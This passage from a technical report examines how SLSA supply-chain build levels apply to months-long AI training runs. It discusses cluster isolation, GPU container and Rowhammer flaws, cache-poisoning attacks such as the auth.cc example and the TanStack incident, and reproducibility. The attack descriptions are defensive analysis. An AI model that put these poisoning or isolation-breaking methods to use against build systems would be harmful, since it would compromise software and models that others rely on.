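| GitHub Actions, job on a self-hosted runner | 5 days | 12 |
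| GitHub Actions, whole workflow run, including time spent waiting for approval | 35 days | 2 |

GitHub also allows only 50 re-runs of a workflow, half the number of restarts in the example run. Even a script that only waits for a cluster to finish training would hit these limits, so the producer would need one job to submit the work and another to collect the weights.

These limits are product decisions, and a company can meet L3 with a scheduler that has none. But they reflect what the designers of two of SLSA's example platforms expected a build to be. A producer who stayed within the limits would have to split training into pieces, each with its own environment and provenance, and pass a checkpoint from one to the next.

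### Why exposure time matters

SLSA includes a question about how long a compromised environment could remain active. For a 20-minute build, the answer is at most 20 minutes, if the platform reliably destroys the environment afterward. An intruder who breaks in at a random moment has 10 minutes left on average, compared with 30 days in a 60-day build.

The extra time lets an intruder study the training code and wait for a night when nobody is watching. They only have to succeed on one machine. Wan and colleagues describe how a hardware fault on one node can corrupt a single gradient (the calculated change to the weights) and contaminate the update that every other node applies. A deliberate change would spread in the same way, and might be mistaken for a hardware fault. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the machines behind one intermittent computing error.

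Cleaning up after an intrusion is also harder in a long training run than in a 20-minute build, which can be repeated in 20 minutes. If an intruder enters the example run on day 20 and the company notices on day 30, the run has saved 240 suspect checkpoints. Going back to day 20 throws away 1.92 million accelerator-hours, and the company can do that only if it can tell from its logs when the intruder arrived.

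One advantage of the long run is that the company has 60 days to notice an intruder before it releases anything, whereas a short build may be on users' machines within an hour.

SLSA's questions also cover how often a platform updates its isolation software. With short builds, a security patch can take effect when the next build starts. The operator of a training cluster may have to choose between interrupting the job and leaving a known vulnerability unpatched. But faults stop the example run about every 14 hours, and the operator could apply security patches at those restarts. ByteDance already holds back changes to training code and applies them when a failure forces a restart. To patch this way, the operator would have to update all 1,000 nodes, not only the one that failed.

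### What jobs on a cluster share

Large training jobs often run on bare-metal nodes, which are physical servers without a layer of virtual machines. An operator can delete a virtual machine in seconds, but a physical server remains after a job ends and soon runs another job. Jobs on these servers also share storage and a network with other jobs running at the same time.

| What jobs share or reuse | How one job could affect another | Possible protection |
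|---|---|---|
| Bare-metal node | A job that gains full control of the server changes its system software, or firmware that survives a disk wipe | Reinstall the node from a clean image and check its firmware before each build |
| Shared file system | An evaluation job with write access overwrites a checkpoint that the training job will load | Give each build its own storage permissions |
| Home directory | A job leaves a startup file or software package that the same user's next job loads automatically | Give each build an empty home directory |
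| Network fabric | A job sends false data to another job's training processes, or writes to their memory over the network | Separate the jobs' traffic and authenticate connections |
| Accelerator memory | A job reads weights that the previous job left there | Clear the memory between jobs |

The home directory is the closest match to the replaced make program. If a researcher's experiment installs an infected package there, and the researcher starts the official run from the same account a week later, every node that mounts the directory could load the package. Reinstalling all 1,000 servers would not remove the package, because the directory is on a separate storage system.

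Data left in accelerator memory is mainly a confidentiality problem, whereas SLSA's guarantees are about influence on the build. A job that reads its predecessor's weights does not alter either job's output. The leftover data does violate SLSA's isolation requirement if it includes a platform secret, or if a program mistakenly uses old values before writing new ones.

Giving the example run whole nodes removes one risk, since no other job then runs on the same accelerators. The run still shares storage and a network with the company's other jobs, and the platform has to keep them apart there too.

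This is also hard for ordinary build services. According to SLSA's *Build Env Track Basics*, part of the draft build environment track, Build L3 usually requires significant changes to existing platforms so that they can maintain ephemeral environments.

### Two isolation failures in GPU software and hardware

In July 2025, researchers at Wiz disclosed a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. A container is supposed to confine a job to its own files and processes. TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* (2025) reported that the flaw let a malicious container take full control of the host machine, and that the danger was greatest in cloud services where customers run their own containers on shared GPU machines. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266*, an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, locates the flaw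 in hooks that the toolkit uses to set up a container and lists its severity as 9.0 out of 10.

An intruder with that control could alter another job on the machine or leave a program for the next one, so a single bug could defeat two of the guarantees. If the machine also held a signing key, the bug could defeat a third. Tenable's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit < 1.17.8 Multiple Vulnerabilities (July 2025)* lists every version before 1.17.8 as affected, so operators had to upgrade to 1.17.8 or later. They would also have had to reinstall any bare-metal node that an attacker might already have used, because upgrading does not remove anything the attacker left there.

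The other failure, a Rowhammer attack, has no such repair. In this attack, a program accesses one row of a memory chip so rapidly that bits flip in neighboring rows, which may hold someone else's data. SLSA's example of forbidden influence is a build that alters the memory of another build on the same machine. An earlier Rowhammer attack on GPUs damaged a model's accuracy by changing its weights in memory.

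The standard defense was error-correcting memory, which repairs any single flipped bit in a small block and detects two. *GPUBreach* (2026), which describes another of these attacks, found that two cloud providers left error correction off by default on some GPUs. Error correction can slow a GPU by up to 10% and takes up about 6% of the memory.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that error correction is not enough. Memory chips try to detect rows under attack and refresh their neighbors, so attackers also access decoy rows to distract this defense. Earlier GPU attacks accessed each decoy as heavily as the rows next to the target. *GPUThor* concentrates on the rows next to the target and produces 72,000 to 377,000 flipped bits per gigabyte with error correction off, up to 500 times as many as the best earlier attack. At that rate, two or three flips sometimes land in the same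 block. With error correction on, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on an RTX A6000. The GPU shuts down after such an error, but this takes about ten milliseconds, during which the attacker's program can use the corrupted data. Lin and colleagues used these errors to gain administrator rights.

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says the attack works with error correction on for all four cards in the study. But Lin and colleagues could test that only on the A6000, because the cloud provider that rented them the other three gave no option to turn error correction on. All four are workstation cards with GDDR6 memory. Large training clusters mostly use accelerators with high-bandwidth memory, and the researchers did not try the attack on those.

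NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August 2026, and OSG (2026), a consortium of research computing sites, alerted its members to the updated guidance four days later. The weakness is in the memory chips, so a software update can't fully fix it. A platform can prevent one tenant from directly attacking another's build by never letting two tenants share a GPU. An attacker alone on a machine could still take control of it and leave it compromised for the next tenant, so wiping the machine between builds becomes more important.

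### Replacement nodes and pre-booted pools

If 40 nodes in the example run fail and the scheduler replaces them, 1,040 machines take part in total, with no more than 1,000 at once. All the machines in a distributed build count as one environment, and SLSA's definition doesn't require every machine to be present from the start, so a replacement joins the same environment. But the control plane has to set up each replacement as carefully as the original nodes, because a machine that joins on day 41 with state left over from another job can affect the rest of the run.

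ByteDance's system often removes a whole group of suspect machines instead of taking the time to find the faulty one, so healthy machines go back into general use with the run's files still on them. The platform has to wipe these machines before another build uses them. It has to wipe a machine again before returning it to the example run if any other job has used it in the meantime.

A pool of pre-booted nodes is harder to judge. ByteDance keeps "warm standbys", machines that it has already set up and that test themselves before joining a job. In trials on 16,384 GPUs, they made recovery up to 10.87 times faster. A standby that has run only the platform's own software meets the purpose of the rule, which is to keep one build's leftovers away from the next. On a strict reading it does not meet the wording, because an environment set up before anyone requests a build cannot have been "provisioned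 solely for this build". Still, SLSA's maintainers evidently regard such pools as normal, since their draft track for build environments has a term for assigning a build to an environment that the platform deployed beforehand.

A pool counts as ephemeral if each node runs only one build and is fully wiped before any reuse. Operators should also replace standby nodes that have waited for weeks, since their software may lack recent patches.

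### The checkpoint as an input

After a fault, the example run loads its latest checkpoint and continues. SLSA forbids one build from influencing the next through persisted state, unless the later build itself requests that state. So even if each launch counts as a separate build, a checkpoint that the job requests by name is a dependency, like the date library's packaging tool.

A checkpoint can be a legitimate build input, but someone reading the provenance can see that it was used only if the provenance records it. Even at L3, the list of dependencies may be incomplete. A launch command such as "resume from the latest checkpoint" does not identify a specific checkpoint, and the one it selects can change if someone adds a file to the folder. If the command gives the checkpoint's digest instead, the digest is an external parameter, which L3 provenance must include.

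A declared checkpoint can still be compromised. If an intruder changes some weights during the 40th launch, the platform could reinstall all 1,000 nodes before the 41st and remove every trace of the intruder's software, but the new launch would still load the altered weights. A fresh environment protects a training run much less than it protects the date library's build, because the library is rebuilt from scratch each time, while the model's weights carry over from one launch to the next.

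When ByteDance's engineers restart a training job by hand, they sometimes go back several steps and repeat them to confirm that the model's error matches the earlier record bit for bit. They do this to check new code, but a checkpoint altered in storage would probably fail the same test. The test would not detect changes made before the repeated steps. It also shows that training can be repeatable over a few steps on one system, even if nobody can count on this for 60 days.

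### Where a build begins and ends

The guarantees about secrets and simultaneous builds apply unchanged to a long job. They concern whether another job can reach the signing key or the run's memory at any given moment, and a longer run only adds more such moments. Applying the rule about later builds, however, requires knowing where one build ends and the next starts. SLSA leaves this open. It defines a build as a process that turns inputs into artifacts within a single environment, which could describe the whole example run or any one of its 101 launches.

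| | The whole run is one build | Each launch is a build |
|---|---|---|
| Clean setup | All nodes on day 1, then each replacement as it joins | All 1,000 nodes, 101 times |
| Checkpoints | Internal state that no other build may alter | Outputs of one build and dependencies of the next |
| Changing the code without resetting the nodes | Allowed by the rule on fresh environments, though the inputs change partway through | Breaks the rule on fresh environments |
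| Longest life of an environment | 60 days | About 14 hours on average |

Treating each launch as a build gives an intruder far less time on any machine, but it adds substantial downtime. If reinstalling every node added 20 minutes to each of the 100 restarts, the cluster would stand idle for 33 hours, or 2.3% of the run. Reinstalling would also undo much of the benefit of ByteDance's system, which updates code in place and keeps the existing environment. In the same trials, this made recovery up to 11.04 times faster. The system also keeps backup copies of the training state on other machines in the job to avoid fetching them from remote storage, and wiping every node would destroy those copies.

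Treating the whole run as one build avoids the overhead but hides the two changes staff made to the configuration. A new learning rate is hard to describe as an external parameter of a build that began with the old one.

A company could instead end a build whenever its external parameters change. The example run would then consist of three builds. The platform would reinstall all the nodes at the two deliberate restarts, which would take 40 minutes, and set up only the replacement nodes at the other 98 restarts. The checkpoint passed from one build to the next would be a declared input with a digest. Environments could still last for weeks, so a cautious operator might add a maximum age, such as seven days, after which the next fault triggers a full reinstallation. SLSA requires neither the rule nor the maximum, so the company would have to publish both for a verifier to know what "ephemeral"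 means in its provenance.

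## Build caches and cache poisoning

A build cache stores files that later builds can reuse instead of downloading or computing them again. For example, when the date library's volunteer releases version 2.5, the platform may still have the packaging tool it downloaded for version 2.4. Each entry has a key, which is the label a build uses to look it up.

Build L3 requires ephemeral environments, so the platform deletes the machine after each build, but the cache survives because its purpose is to carry files from one build to the next. L3 allows caches only if no build can inject false entries into a cache that another build uses, an attack called cache poisoning. The specification also states that the output "MUST be identical whether or not the cache is used".

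The ban on cache poisoning and the rule that output must be identical with or without the cache are different requirements, although SLSA presents them as equivalent. An outdated cache can break the identical-output rule by accident. If it holds last month's packaging tool and the build would otherwise have fetched today's, the output may change even though nobody tampered with the cache. Matching outputs also don't show that the cache is safe from later poisoning, so an assessor has to find out who can write to it as well as compare outputs.

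### The auth.cc example

SLSA illustrates cache poisoning with a source file, auth.cc, that calls CheckAuth(ctx) to check a user's authorization. The compiler gcc turns auth.cc into auth.o, a file of machine code that goes into the finished program. Compiling a large project is slow, so the platform caches auth.o.

In the first version of the example, the cache key is only the digest of auth.cc. The attacker builds the genuine auth.cc, but with a compiler flag that replaces CheckAuth(ctx) with "true". The resulting auth.o lets everyone in, and the cache stores it under the digest of auth.cc. When the official build needs auth.o, it computes the same digest and uses the attacker's file instead of compiling its own. The attacker has not changed the source or written to the cache directly. The official build's provenance accurately lists the official repository and the normal flags, because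 the malicious flag was used in a different build.

The remedy is a cache key that covers everything that could affect the file. SLSA's solution combines the digest of auth.cc, the command line and the digest of gcc, so the attacker's flag produces a different key and the official build does not retrieve the attacker's file. The general recommendation is to cover the "transitive closure" of the inputs, meaning the inputs and all their direct and indirect dependencies. If auth.cc includes other source files, the three-part key is incomplete, because an attacker could alter one of those files without changing the key.

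In the second version, the key is complete, but the tenant's steps can write any content under it. The attacker notes the key from an official build, compiles a malicious auth.o and stores it under that key. The next official build uses the malicious file because nothing checks that it was produced from the inputs the key describes.

For a downloaded file, the cache could avoid this by using the file's own digest as the key, which the build can recompute. That doesn't work for auth.o, because nobody knows the digest of a compiled file before compiling it. SLSA therefore accepts either a cache that only the control plane can write to or one where each entry has its own L3 provenance. In the second case, compiling auth.cc counts as a separate build, with a record of the source, flags, compiler and resulting digest. A later build accepts the entry only if the recorded inputs match the key and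 the digest matches the file. The attacker can still compile a malicious auth.o, but its provenance will show the flag that made it malicious.

SLSA recommends complete keys but requires one of the two protections for entries. Restricting writes to the control plane is not enough by itself. With the incomplete key from the first version, the control plane would store the attacker's auth.o under the digest of auth.cc, as designed. The control plane must also track how each file was produced, because it offers no protection if it stores whatever the tenant's steps submit.

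### Ultralytics, December 2024

Ultralytics is a Python package for training and running computer vision models. In December 2024, attackers published four malicious versions of it in two rounds, according to *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) by PyPI, Python's main package registry. The first-round versions installed a cryptocurrency miner on users' machines. They came out through the project's normal release workflow, after the attackers targeted the GitHub Actions cache that the workflow used for builds.

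The first round of malicious packages had valid attestations. Socket reported that William Woodruff of the security company Trail of Bits, who analyzed the attack, said the project's workflow had produced the attestations and PyPI had verified them. Malicious packages with valid provenance therefore existed before TanStack's in 2026.

The attestations showed investigators that the releases had come through the workflow and not from a stolen upload token, so the malicious code had entered either in the source repository or during the build. Woodruff said the signed timestamp and exact source reference also supported the theory of a poisoned cache.

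In the second round, the attackers uploaded packages directly with an old token that the project had never revoked. These versions had no attestations and matched no activity in the repository. PyPI expects such attacks to become less effective once installation tools record where a package's releases normally come from. That check would have helped against the second round, but it would have accepted the packages from the first.

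### TanStack, May 2026

The attack on TanStack's npm packages is the best documented recent case. The attacker opened a pull request from a fork, and a misconfigured workflow ran the attacker's code with the trusted repository's access. That code poisoned a cache of downloaded packages under the key that the release workflow would later look up (SLSA, 2026). GitHub shared the cache between the two workflows, so the release job restored the poisoned files and ran the code that stole its identity token.

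According to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, anyone who installed an affected version that day should treat the machine as compromised, because the malware stole cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and SSH keys. The worm spread to more than 170 packages, including some in the namespace of the AI company Mistral.

The first L3 requirement to fail was the ban on injecting false cache entries. According to SLSA, two other L3 guarantees were also missing, because the build could reach its signing identity and the attacker's code carried over from one job to another. The platform met only L2, which requires none of these. SLSA's maintainers say an L3 platform would have blocked the cache attack, but no Build level covers the workflow misconfiguration that let the attacker in.

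The provenance accurately recorded that the job ran on a GitHub-hosted machine, from the repository TanStack/router, using the release workflow on the main branch. A verifier that expected those values would have accepted the packages. Their contents were not what this workflow makes from that repository, though a reader of the provenance would naturally conclude that they were. Even L3 provenance need not list the cache entries that a build restores.

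More secure caches would not prevent every case of this kind. The June 2026 attack on Red Hat's packages, for example, relied on unreviewed commits instead of a cache. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in September the security company CloudSEK linked a campaign named GHAPPIER to another compromised npm package with valid provenance. A broader defense is npm's staged publishing, introduced in May 2026, which holds a new version until someone approves it with a second authentication factor. GitHub says it is optional, but it can stop a release regardless of how the attacker got into the pipeline.

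### GitHub's changes to its cache

Until June 2026, GitHub let every workflow write to the cache, including workflows that an outsider could trigger. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that such workflows could now read the cache of the project's default branch but not write to it. If one tries to save an entry there, the job logs a warning and continues. The TanStack attacker exploited a workflow with one of the restricted triggers, so the change should block that route.

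In September, GitHub added a cache-mode setting that lets projects limit a workflow's access to the cache (Gooding, 2026, *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk*).

These changes reduce the number of jobs that can poison a cache, but they don't by themselves satisfy L3. Jobs triggered by a maintainer's push or a schedule can still write to the shared cache. An infected packaging tool running in one of those jobs could plant an entry for the next release, which L3 forbids even within one project. Moving the release to a reusable workflow on its own virtual machine would not help if that workflow restored a cache that ordinary jobs could write to. The simplest protection is to avoid shared caches when building a release, as PyPI advises. For the date library, this would mean downloading the packaging tool again, which takes seconds.

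### Five caches in a training job

Training jobs cache much larger files than software builds do, usually of several kinds. SLSA suggests asking a platform's operator which caches builds can use, how entries get into them and how the platform validates the contents before use. The table gives typical answers for a training cluster, though the details vary with the software.

| Cache | Who writes it | What the key usually covers | Would a later run notice a false entry? |
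|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled kernels (small programs that run on the accelerators) | The training process, on first use | Kernel code, compiler version and accelerator type | Only if the kernel crashes or its errors are large |
| Container layers (the pieces of a container image) | The job that builds the image; each node keeps a copy | The layer's own digest when a node downloads it; the build instruction when a job builds it | Yes, during a download by digest; rarely, if someone alters the unpacked copy |
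| Installed packages | The package manager, running as the tenant | Name and version, sometimes a digest | Only if the installer checks a digest from a trusted list |
| Tokenized datasets (text already converted into the numbers that the model reads) | A data preparation job | Dataset name or path, and some of the settings | Almost never |
| Downloaded base models | The first job that requests the model | Model name and revision, sometimes a digest | Only if the job checks a digest or signature before loading |

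The tenant's own steps write most of these entries, as in the second auth.cc attack. False packages and kernels are programs, so they could interfere with the training process as well as affect the model, whereas a false dataset can normally affect only what the model learns.

Installed packages may not be the safest of the five, even though many package managers record digests. Ryan (2026), in *Package managers have an integrity problem*, tested whether 25 popular package managers would detect malicious code injected by a compromised package repository. Fewer than half used lockfiles (lists of the exact packages to install) that checked for tampering by default, and only two verified every package they downloaded. Ryan did not test training clusters, but a cluster's internal copy of a package registry plays the same role for its nodes as the repository in Ryan's test. If an attacker poisoned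 that copy, many installers would probably accept the tampered packages.

The first auth.cc attack also works on tokenized datasets, where it can happen by accident. Suppose the cache key covers the dataset's name and the tokenizer but omits a setting that filters out spam and known malicious pages. A researcher prepares the data with the filter off for a small experiment. A week later, the example run requests the same dataset with the filter on, but it receives the researcher's files because the key is the same, and it trains on the unfiltered text. The run's provenance still lists the official dataset and the correct filter setting. Training proceeds normally because a few bad pages in a large dataset hardly change the model's average error.

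### Checking entries instead of outputs

An assessor could test the identical-output rule on the date library by building version 2.4 with and without the cache and comparing the files. The assessor could not use this test on the example run, because a repeated training run gives different weights even if every cache entry is genuine.

Almost any large training run would therefore fail the rule if it were read literally, however well the company protected its caches. The company can still meet the rule's purpose by checking that each cache entry is what the run would have downloaded or computed without the cache. The best way to check depends on the type of entry.

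Downloaded files are the easiest to check, since the company can record the digest of a base model or package when it approves the file and check the file against that digest at every use. Converting text into tokens normally gives the same result each time, so a separate machine can repeat the conversion and compare the output files.

Repeating only a sample of the conversion takes less compute but is a much weaker check. Suppose the tokenized dataset has 10,000 files and the company reconverts 100 of them, chosen at random. If an attacker has altered 100 files, the company has a nearly two-thirds chance of finding at least one. If the attacker has altered only one, the chance falls to 1%. One file could easily hold the several hundred poisoned pages from the earlier example, so sampling is better at finding careless mistakes than targeted attacks.

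Compiled kernels are the hardest to compare. Some training software tries several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest, so two untampered compilations may choose versions that round numbers differently. Engineers can compare a kernel's results with those of a trusted version on test inputs, but a malicious kernel could pass those tests and malfunction only on other inputs. SLSA's remedy, giving each cache entry its own L3 provenance, is more useful here because it shows which code and compiler produced the kernel without requiring a second compilation to match.

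### Rebuilding caches on a thousand nodes

A company could avoid much of this checking by starting with empty caches, but refilling them on a large cluster takes time. If the example run needed ten minutes to refill its caches at each of its 101 launches, the accelerators would be idle for about 17 hours in total, which is 1.2% of the run, or roughly 135,000 accelerator-hours. With a 20-gigabyte container image, the 1,000 nodes would also download 20 terabytes at each launch and about 2 petabytes over the run.

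L3 doesn't necessarily require the company to empty the caches at every restart, because its rule concerns a cache that *another* build uses. If the company treats the example run as three builds, separated by the two deliberate restarts, it could empty the caches three times and reuse them at the other 98 restarts. The total wait would be 30 minutes, or 4,000 accelerator-hours.

Emptying the caches wastes far less computing than a successful attack would. If the company discovered on day 30 that a false kernel had affected the run from the start, it would have to discard 5.76 million accelerator-hours of training. Counting only this loss, emptying the caches three times is worthwhile if the chance that it prevents such an attack is more than 1 in 1,440. For emptying them at every launch, the chance would have to be more than about 1 in 43, which is much harder to justify. The calculation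 leaves out the harm from releasing a model with a back door, which could be far greater than the cost of the computing.

Giving each node its own cache would limit the spread of a false entry, but a bad kernel on one node could still affect the weights everywhere. A more efficient approach is for a separate, trusted job to compile the kernels once and publish them in a cache that the training nodes can only read. That job needs strong protection, because one false entry from it would reach all 8,000 accelerators.

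It makes sense for the company to rebuild its cached kernels at the start of each build, because they are quick to rebuild and hard to check. Tokenized datasets are slow to rebuild but easy to check, so it makes sense to keep them cached and verify their digests. If the example run's dataset took up 60 terabytes, hashing it at one gigabyte per second would take one machine almost 17 hours, or 1,000 machines about a minute at that rate each.

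A check on day 1 would not detect a change that someone made to a file on day 30, before the run read it. Each node should check each file as it reads it, against a list of digests that the training team cannot change. The hashing still takes about a minute per node in total, spread over 60 days.

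## Why hermetic and reproducible builds are no longer required

Comparing a cached build with an uncached one works only if the build produces the same output each time. Version 0.1 of SLSA included this reproducibility in its top level, SLSA 4, along with tight control over build inputs. Version 1.0 dropped that level in 2023, and version 1.2 has not restored it.

### What SLSA 4 asked for

SLSA's old requirements included hermetic builds at SLSA 4. The producer had to declare every step, source and dependency "up front with immutable references", and the steps had to run without network access. An immutable reference, such as a storage address that includes the file's digest, always points to the same artifact. A reference to "the latest version of the packaging tool" doesn't qualify because it points to a different artifact after each new release.

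The provenance also had to list every dependency available during the build, including the initial state of the machine. Today's L3 allows this list to be incomplete.

The reproducibility rule, unlike the hermetic rule, let a producer supply a justification if its build could not give bit-for-bit identical output. A training team could therefore have met the reproducibility rule by explaining that its accelerators add numbers in varying order. The build service could pass on a producer's claim of reproducibility without testing it, and a consumer could reject a build that failed to reproduce.

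Version 0.1 was an alpha release, and its maintainers warned that levels 3 and 4 were especially likely to change.

### Four properties of one build

Suppose the date library's script runs in a fresh virtual machine that no other build can influence. It installs a packaging tool by digest, downloads today's time zone rules from a website, and writes the current time into the finished file.

| Property | What it means | Does this build have it? | What the volunteer could change |
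|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | No outside influence that the build did not request | Yes | Nothing |
| Pinned | Every build uses exactly the same inputs | Only for the packaging tool | Name the time zone list by digest too |
| Hermetic | The build uses only inputs declared in advance | No | Have the platform fetch both files first, then turn off the network |
| Reproducible | The same inputs give identical output | No | Write a fixed time into the file instead of the current one |

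If the volunteer makes only the second and third changes, the build becomes hermetic, but the clock still alters the output. Reproducibility doesn't guarantee isolation either. The corrected script could produce identical files on every clean machine while malware on the volunteer's laptop inserts a back door into the copy built there. Anyone who rebuilt the file elsewhere would notice that its digest differed.

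### Why version 1.0 left them out

In July 2022, while SLSA's contributors were planning the next release, Lock (2022) argued in *1.0 proposal and next steps* for calling it 1.0 to signal that organizations could start adopting the specification. Lock wanted to keep levels 1 to 3 and drop level 4 to send that signal with the most confidence. Lock also suggested leaving a draft of level 4 on the website so that people who knew the old levels would not be surprised.

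The release candidate in February 2023 kept those three levels. SLSA (2023) listed the removal of the SLSA 4 requirements as one of only two substantive changes to the rules for producing artifacts, and still planned a Build L4. With the final release, SLSA's maintainers said hermetic builds were among the concepts at "significant risk of breaking changes", because they still had to address concerns about version 0.1. Addressing those concerns first would have delayed the release, and they thought "a small but stable base" was more valuable. They called the release "less ambitious" than its predecessor.

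In *Introducing*, a 2023 mailing-list post, David A. Wheeler, who had urged SLSA to include reproducible builds, instead links their omission to a 2022 survey in which over half of respondents rated the practice extremely or very difficult. Wheeler adds that SLSA deliberately left out level 4 to allow more time for discussion. Rust Foundation's *New SLSA++ Survey Reveals Real-World Developer Approaches to Software Supply Chain Security* reports the same result for hermetic builds. But the survey found no statistically significant relationship between how difficult people considered a practice and whether they adopted it, so difficulty alone is a weak argument for leaving a practice out.

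Another plausible reason is that these requirements would force changes to each build. A producer can usually move from L2 to L3 by choosing a better platform, but making a build hermetic requires finding every download in the script and declaring it. This explanation fits SLSA's principles for designing levels, which recommend separating infrastructure work from changes in users' behavior. However, this is an inference, because the rationale published with version 1.0 does not mention it.

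### Build L4 since then

SLSA's *Future directions* lists pinned dependencies, hermetic builds, complete dependency lists and reproducible builds as candidates that "may or may not" be part of a future Build L4. Wheeler has taken on shepherding the work.

By late November 2026, there was little public sign of progress on L4, and SLSA's list of current activities did not mention it. The maintainers have not announced that they are dropping it, and some users still want it. Smith (2025), a developer at the software company SAS Institute, asks for the same four properties that SLSA lists, in almost the same words, in the guest post *Supply Chain Robots, Electric Sheep, and SLSA*.

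### Verified reproducible builds

Producers can still use reproducibility to meet the existing levels. Suppose the volunteer removes the clock and the undeclared download from the date library's script, builds version 2.5 on a laptop and publishes it. A hosted platform then builds the same commit, gets a file with the same digest and signs provenance for it. Malware on the laptop cannot have altered the published file, because the platform produced an identical one. SLSA allows a platform to generate L2 provenance through "an after-the-fact reproducible build".

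If two or more independent platforms confirm each other's results, SLSA calls the build "verified reproducible". An attacker would have to compromise every platform so that each produced the same doctored file. SLSA's maintainers say a well-designed combination of platforms can satisfy all the Build requirements and be more trustworthy than any single platform.

Verifiers can use the optional label SLSA_BUILD_REPRODUCED to record such a result in a Verification Summary Attestation. SLSA reserves the label for artifacts with provenance from at least two independently operated platforms, all of which the issuer of the summary trusts. The label is separate from the levels, so an L3 artifact may lack it.

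SLSA's maintainers give several reasons for not requiring everyone to verify builds by rebuilding on several platforms. Rebuilding does not reveal bad source code or an infected dependency, because every platform starts from the same inputs. The platforms may also share a weakness. If they all run the same pipeline software, an attacker who can exploit a flaw in it by sending a build request can compromise all of them. A company with private code would have to either show it to several outside rebuilders, which the maintainers consider unacceptable in many cases, or develop several independent systems of its own, which they consider too expensive.

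A single match can also be luck, because a build with some randomness may happen to give the same output twice (Suozzo, 2025, *"Reproducible build" definition in OpenSSF glossary*). A contributor to *Verified vs. Verifiable Reproducible Builds* had seen a build that put a list of two items in random order, so it appeared reproducible about half the time. Suozzo adds that a build may become impractical to repeat later, when its inputs are no longer available or cost too much.

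In May 2026, two open-source developers disagreed about whether a reproducible build needs provenance. Piotr P. Karwasz accepted that the builder's identity no longer matters for trust in a file that anyone can reproduce, but argued that provenance lets a consumer decide whether to trust the file before rebuilding it. Bourg replied that, without a use for it, provenance looked like "a lot of paperwork for little benefit", and preferred to put the effort into making builds reproducible. Bourg's objection is reasonable for the date library, which takes four minutes to rebuild, but Karwasz's argument is much stronger for a training run, where a rebuild could take two months.

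### Could training be hermetic?

Pinning is feasible for most pretraining, because a frozen dataset, a container image and a configuration file all have digests. Declaring everything in advance is harder. In the example run, staff chose the second data mixture after training had started. But if the company treats the run as three builds, it can declare each build's inputs when that build starts, including the checkpoint it continues from.

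The ban on network access needs some interpretation, since 8,000 accelerators training one model must exchange results. All the machines count as one build environment, so a reasonable rule would allow traffic between them and block everything else. The data is usually on network storage, where the control plane could give the job read-only access to files with declared digests. A job that contacts Sigstore every hour to sign a checkpoint also breaks the ban, so the company would have to move signing into the control plane. Reinforcement learning in which a model browses live websites could be hermetic only if the company replaced the sites with saved copies.

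Under version 0.1, the provenance would also have had to cover the initial state of all 1,040 machines used, including the 40 replacements. One digest could cover a shared disk image, but the machines' firmware might differ. The draft track for build environments covers this kind of machine state separately.

A hermetic run would have protected the company from a training script that secretly downloaded extra text, but not from the poisoned pages already in the dataset when the company froze it.

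### Why two runs give different weights

Computers store most of the numbers used in training with a limited number of digits, and round the result of each calculation. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 again gives 1,000 after rounding. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Accelerators work in binary and usually keep more digits for sums, but the order of addition can change the result in the same way.

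Every training step involves a huge number of such sums. To save time, each accelerator splits them among many small processors working in parallel. If the software adds the partial results in whatever order they arrive, the total can differ slightly between runs.

The accelerators then combine their totals over the network in a step called a reduction. The order of addition depends partly on how many accelerators take part. If the example run continued on 990 nodes after a fault instead of waiting for ten replacements, the software would group the numbers differently, and the rounding would change even if each chip behaved identically. To repeat Beam's reinforcement learning exactly, Reflection AI would probably have to resize the job in the same ways at the same steps.

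Different chip models and software versions can also round differently. If two training runs differ slightly in one weight, that difference affects the calculations in the next step, and after many steps the runs have clearly different weights.

Engineers can remove much of this variation by fixing the order of addition, the random seeds, the kernels and the number of accelerators. This usually slows training somewhat, because processors that finish early have to wait their turn. ByteDance's bit-for-bit checks after manual restarts rely on exact repetition, but only over a few steps on one system. An independent platform would find this harder, since it would need matching hardware and software and would have to keep every step identical for 60 days.

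### The cost of repeating the example run

The example run uses 8,000 accelerators for 1,440 hours, or 11.52 million accelerator-hours. Repeating it would cost about $29 million at an assumed price of $2.50 per accelerator-hour. The second platform would also need access to the company's private code and data. Few organizations have 8,000 suitable accelerators available for two months, and some of those are competitors.

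An auditor could instead repeat small parts of the run by loading one hourly checkpoint, training for an hour with the recorded data and settings, and comparing the result with the next checkpoint. Each test would take 8,000 accelerator-hours and cost $20,000 at the same price. The tests are independent, so the auditor could run several at once.

The company would have to commit to its checkpoints before the auditor chose which hours to test. Otherwise it could prepare valid-looking checkpoints for those hours alone. The signed chain of 1,440 checkpoint digests would be enough of a commitment if the company published it or gave it to the auditor as the run progressed. The auditor could then choose hours at random during the run, and the company would not have to store all 11 petabytes until the end.

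With 14 tests, the auditor would repeat about 1% of the run for $280,000. If someone had interfered with a tenth of the hours, the auditor would have about a 77% chance of testing at least one of them. If someone had altered the weights in only one hour, the chance would be 1%. The comparison also has to be exact, or nearly so, because an attacker can hide small changes within any difference the auditor accepts as rounding.

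### Cryptographic proofs of training

A cryptographic proof lets a verifier check the work without repeating any of it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes a system in which a company proves that it started from a public model, followed a declared training procedure and used data it had committed to. The proofs are "zero-knowledge", meaning that they do not reveal the data.

The system covers LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Proving a single step with texts of 2,048 tokens took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds. The final proof was about 4 to 6 megabytes, and a verifier could check it in less than 0.2 seconds.

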